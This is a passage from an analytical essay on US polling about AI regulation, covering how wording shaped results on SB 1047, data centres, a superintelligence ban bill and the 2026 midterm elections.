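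AIPI also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and presents this as evidence that the wording doesn't matter much. It says the framings used split samples, but the published results give separate sample sizes for follow-up questions and none for these eight, so everyone seems to have answered all of them. If so, people who had just backed one kind of review may have backed the next partly to be consistent.

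The framings also describe different policies. The lowest figure, 59%, was for letting government experts test models for national-security risks, while 71% supported a bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests before release. Much of the difference may come from who does the testing. More Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) backed the government tests, which the question described as something the federal government was already doing with AI companies. Because Trump was in office, respondents probably associated the policy with him.

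The results for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, were similar to those for the ban on more powerful systems. When the alternative was to allow new data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents would have banned them from their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative included guardrails on AI, while 47% would have allowed them. Support for the ban fell from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans.

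The guardrails included job protections such as retraining, as well as safety requirements, so the 19-point drop does not measure the appeal of safety rules alone. AIPI also overstates one result when it writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. The only other option in that question was a data centre without guardrails, so respondents could not reject the data centre altogether. When a question allowed them to, 44% of Democrats accepted the data centre and 44% rejected it.

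### When the question names a cost

Most of these questions put little emphasis on the drawbacks that opponents see in regulation, which are less innovation and, above all, the loss of the American lead over China. Gallup's choice between rules and speed included slower development as a drawback but did not mention China. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, only one support-or-oppose question mentioned China in its opposing argument, and it had the lowest support of all the support-or-oppose questions. It proposed shared international safety standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Among Republicans, 49% supported them and 33% opposed them. The mention of China may not be the whole reason for the lower support, since the opposing argument also included a warning about foreign influence over American companies.

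*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News question about China in which 8 in 10 respondents chose care over speed. The question is a less demanding test than it seems, because respondents could choose care without agreeing that the United States would fall behind. Many may have thought the country could be careful and still lead.

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if this might mean giving up the lead in AI to China. A majority did, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Among Republicans, more favoured the rules than opposed them. In March 2025, when the company's question instead mentioned making American companies less competitive globally, a majority of every party preferred the stricter rules. Republican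 support may have fallen between the two polls, or mentioning China may have reduced it. Nobody can tell which, because both the date and the wording changed.

A majority in the 2025 survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and a lead over China, and choose safety when they have to pick one. This fits the Change Research polls, but respondents in the Politico poll split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. The majority for safety is smaller on this trade-off than on any other, and it may not appear with every wording.

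Another way to test support is to show people the best arguments against regulation before they answer. The University of Maryland did this with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, using briefings and arguments that experts from both sides had reviewed. The survey covered AI that makes decisions about people's lives, in areas such as hiring, health care and criminal justice. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59–69% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, while 77–84% found the arguments in favour convincing. After weighing both, 79% wanted these AI programs to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use.

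This is better evidence than answers to a bare question, because respondents still chose the rules after hearing objections they found plausible. Support had also been similar in March 2024, at 81% for the tests and 77% for the audits. But at least 36% of respondents must have found both arguments in any opposing pair convincing (77 + 59 − 100). Some were no doubt weighing two good points, but others may have agreed with everything they read. The sample came from opt-in panels, including Cint, where Pew found such respondents hard to screen out. Respondents had also read a briefing that most voters never will, so the 79% is an estimate of what Americans would think if they heard both sides.

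In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals instead of answering yes-or-no questions, so they could not agree with everything. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers work out how much each feature affected the choice.

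Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation, roughly 56% to 44%. This effect was about four times that of either of the other two features. The margin is much smaller than in the American polls, but the two measures are not directly comparable because many pairs of proposals would have shared the same aim. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

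## Polls commissioned by campaigners and industry

In the summer of 2024, campaigners and business groups in California published polls on the same bill and reported opposite results. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to make plans to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. AIPI found in July that Californians supported it by 59% to 20%. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which likely voters opposed it by 46% to 28%. AIPI then agreed the wording of a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI, and in September likely voters supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

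Differences in wording are the most likely reason for the gap of more than 30 points. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents from online panels, so chance can't explain a gap that large. Timing can't explain it either, because AIPI ran another poll in early August, at about the same time as the Chamber's, and found 65% support, as Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect.

### Three descriptions of one bill

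AIPI's results sheet, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), gives the full July question. AIPI told respondents that the bill would make companies test advanced AI for safety and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken proper precautions. It then gave the supporters' argument that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The opponents' argument, which came last and was longer, was that the bill would create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest.

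That is a fair summary, but AIPI left out the Frontier Model Division, a new state body that would have overseen compliance. When AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill separately, the division was the least popular, with 53% support, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures. Mentioning it in the main question might have lowered support for the bill by a few points.

Bold Decision, the firm that ran the August poll, prepared its respondents very differently. Rosenblatt's (2024) memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, lists the questions in order. Before mentioning the bill, the firm told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. It then described SB 1047 as creating an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It said small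 startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies and jobs away. It gave respondents no argument for the bill and didn't mention the disasters the bill was meant to prevent.

The claim about startups was misleading. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. The state attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had either ignored its own safety plan or had a plan that fell short of industry best practice. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted its financial penalties, but those penalties did not apply to small startups.

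Wiener called the question a "push poll". Strictly, a push poll is a fake survey that spreads damaging claims to large numbers of voters, whereas Bold Decision ran a real survey with a leading question. The Chamber can also be criticized for getting the figures into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes on the bill and publishing the full results only later.

| Poll, 2024 | What respondents read about the bill | Arguments given | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
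|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, liability for catastrophic harm | For and against | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Bold Decision, August | State agency, fines for small startups | Against only | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, state board, lawsuits by the attorney general | For and against | 62% | 25% | 13% |

None of the three questions mentioned the $100 million threshold. In AIPI's July poll, this omission probably lowered support for the bill, because respondents read that it might harm small developers most but not that it exempted nearly all of them.

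The September wording, which appears in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, was the most complete of the three because it covered both the state board and the attorney general's power to sue. The opposing argument was about harm to open-source AI and the concentration of power in a few companies, and did not mention jobs or businesses leaving the state. This time the supporters' argument came last.

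The joint poll counters the suspicion that AIPI got its majority by writing a one-sided question. A sceptic helped write the joint poll's question, which included the parts of the bill that AIPI had left out, and support held up. The Chamber's 46% opposition therefore looks like a product of the description that came before its question.

But Ball agreed only to the questions. AIPI still drew the sample from web panels, and a business group would have picked different objections. The poll also didn't establish that Californians had a view of SB 1047 before someone described it to them, and many probably had none if one paragraph can move support from 28% to 62%.

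AIPI was also selective, taking its headline ratio of 2.5 to 1 from the question with the widest lead. After respondents received more arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they also learned which politicians, scientists and companies were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. These questions measure something slightly different from support for the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

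### Loaded choices and message tests

Critics of regulation make similar complaints about polls from the other side. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. In *Polling as Propaganda*, ITIF accuses Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, of using false choices, loaded language and selective figures in a 2026 report. ITIF calls the report a party messaging document presented as a study of public opinion.

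The complaint about false choices is mostly fair when applied to a question in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). Blue Rose asked 6,594 people which of two priorities mattered more for the government. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits technology companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose the first by 58% to 20%. The two drawbacks were badly matched, because many more people object to job losses than to limits on technology companies' profits. But ITIF made the question look worse than it was by quoting the second option without the words about America outcompeting the rest of the world, which were the best reason to choose it.

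ITIF's claim that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy is weaker. Blue Rose did find that 64% thought things in America were "rigged for the elite", but that question offered "mostly fair for everyone" as the alternative and didn't mention AI. Blue Rose asked it in December 2025 and asked the AI questions in separate surveys in January and March 2026. The phrase about using technology to "further stack the deck" comes from the report's summary and isn't in any published question. The more serious problem is that Blue Rose also says in the summary that voters see living costs and AI as "one unified threat", which none of its published questions tests.

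The summary also appears to contain an error that ITIF missed. Blue Rose writes that 57% of Americans say the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, but the only overall figure of 57% in its published results is the share who say that *AI* is moving too fast.

Quoting only one result from Blue Rose's polling can make the public look calm or frightened about AI. ITIF objects that Blue Rose emphasized the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and buried an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future development. Both results appear on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF leaves out, in which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

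The charge about messaging is correct, and Blue Rose is fairly open about it. Part of its report is a message test, and may well be a good one. The last slide compares how much different videos raised support for Democrats, using experiments on more than 1,000 videos. The sample script begins by claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

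Navigator Research, the progressive-aligned pollster, ran a simpler message test on data centres in *Views of AI and data centers*. It showed people an argument for building more of them and then tested replies. A reply about building them in a way that protects consumers and the environment scored a net +44, while one about slowing or stopping construction scored +4. The test shows campaigners which reply to use, but either score alone would give readers a badly distorted idea of what the public wants.

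Sponsors can also include an argument in the answer they offer respondents. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's safety online, was leading a coalition against a budget bill proposal to stop states from regulating AI when it polled 1,022 voters about the proposal. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 50% of Republicans opposed the provision, but 68% agreed that Congress should not block state laws "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". The mention of children probably explains much of the 18-point difference.

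### A bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence

A September 2026 poll seemed to show support for a much more drastic law than SB 1047. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which FLI's survey called "superhuman AI". Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, put a question about it to a sample of over 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans.

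Common Dreams, a progressive news site, paraphrases the question instead of printing it, and doesn't say whether anyone paid Data for Progress to ask it. Its report therefore falls short of the disclosure ABC News requires before covering a poll. The narrow gap between the parties is weak evidence that the question didn't name Sanders. He is one of the best-known figures on the American left, so naming him would probably have lowered Republican support.

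The voters polled can only have judged a description of the bill, though the headline is that they back it. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill two weeks after Data for Progress released the results, and the introduced version would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

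The definition of superintelligence matters even more. Common Dreams describes the banned systems as able to both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar use a much broader definition, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Someone who wants to outlaw an uncontrollable superhuman machine may not want to outlaw one that is only as capable as a person. If Data for Progress used a description like the one in Common Dreams, the 68% applies to a narrower ban than the one in the bill.

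Respondents also had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together. Later that month, Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran FLI's survey, asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence alone, defining it as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". In that poll, 58% opposed companies building it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The ten-point difference between the polls could come from the samples, the wording or the first poll's inclusion of a pause.

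The finding that a majority opposes building superintelligence is believable, because polls with different sponsors agree. Support for this bill is much less certain, because Common Dreams does not mention whether respondents were offered a milder option. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell sharply when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead.

### Wide support and the effect on votes

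People who doubt that these majorities matter often accept the percentages but argue that voters who support AI rules in polls will base their votes on other issues. This objection concerns salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues and whether it affects their vote.

In July 2024, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* asked Californians how their state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, and 16% said less likely. Among Republicans, 30% said more likely and 25% less likely, so a Republican legislator had little to gain from supporting the bill.

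Even the 38% is probably too high. Respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill, and few voters in a real election would know how their representative had voted on it. Respondents' views also seem to have been tentative. When AIPI asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, 34% were not sure. Two questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option, and 60% said "just right", presumably including many who had been unsure about signing it.

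AI has become a higher priority since then. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on most. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise for any issue. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but behind health care (41%), jobs and the economy (44%) and rising prices (61%). In the same October poll, 66% wanted more regulation, but at least two-thirds of them did not put AI among their top five priorities (21 ÷ 66 is 32%). Navigator's progressive leaning is no obvious reason to doubt the ranking, and Blue Rose Research found much the same earlier in the year, when AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had risen the most.

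The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first real chance to see whether AI affected how people voted. Politicians thought it might, at least on the issue of data centres. Campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and early September, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

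PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. In CBS News exit polls, however, over half of voters called data centres a major factor. The two results are compatible because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue.

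CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that opposition to data centres helped Democrats, since most people who opposed having one nearby voted Democratic. This is weak evidence that the issue changed anyone's vote, because most Republicans also opposed local data centres and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters can also object to a data centre because of electricity bills or noise without having a view on safety tests for AI models.

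The other evidence comes from super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Public First, a network that spends in favour of AI regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

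That reading gives Public First's cause too much credit. Most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. The AI groups spent about $4.1 million on the losing side in South Carolina. The losing candidates were also mostly Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and supporting regulation didn't protect Republicans. White notes that Public First itself spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, who lost in November. Public First did better in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican incumbent who lost.

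Party loyalty could not decide a Democratic primary in New York, but the race was still a weak test of support for AI regulation because no leading candidate opposed it. Leading the Future, a super PAC with links to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made Alex Bores its main target because he supported AI safety laws, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill and wanted a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin may be right that the attacks helped Bores.
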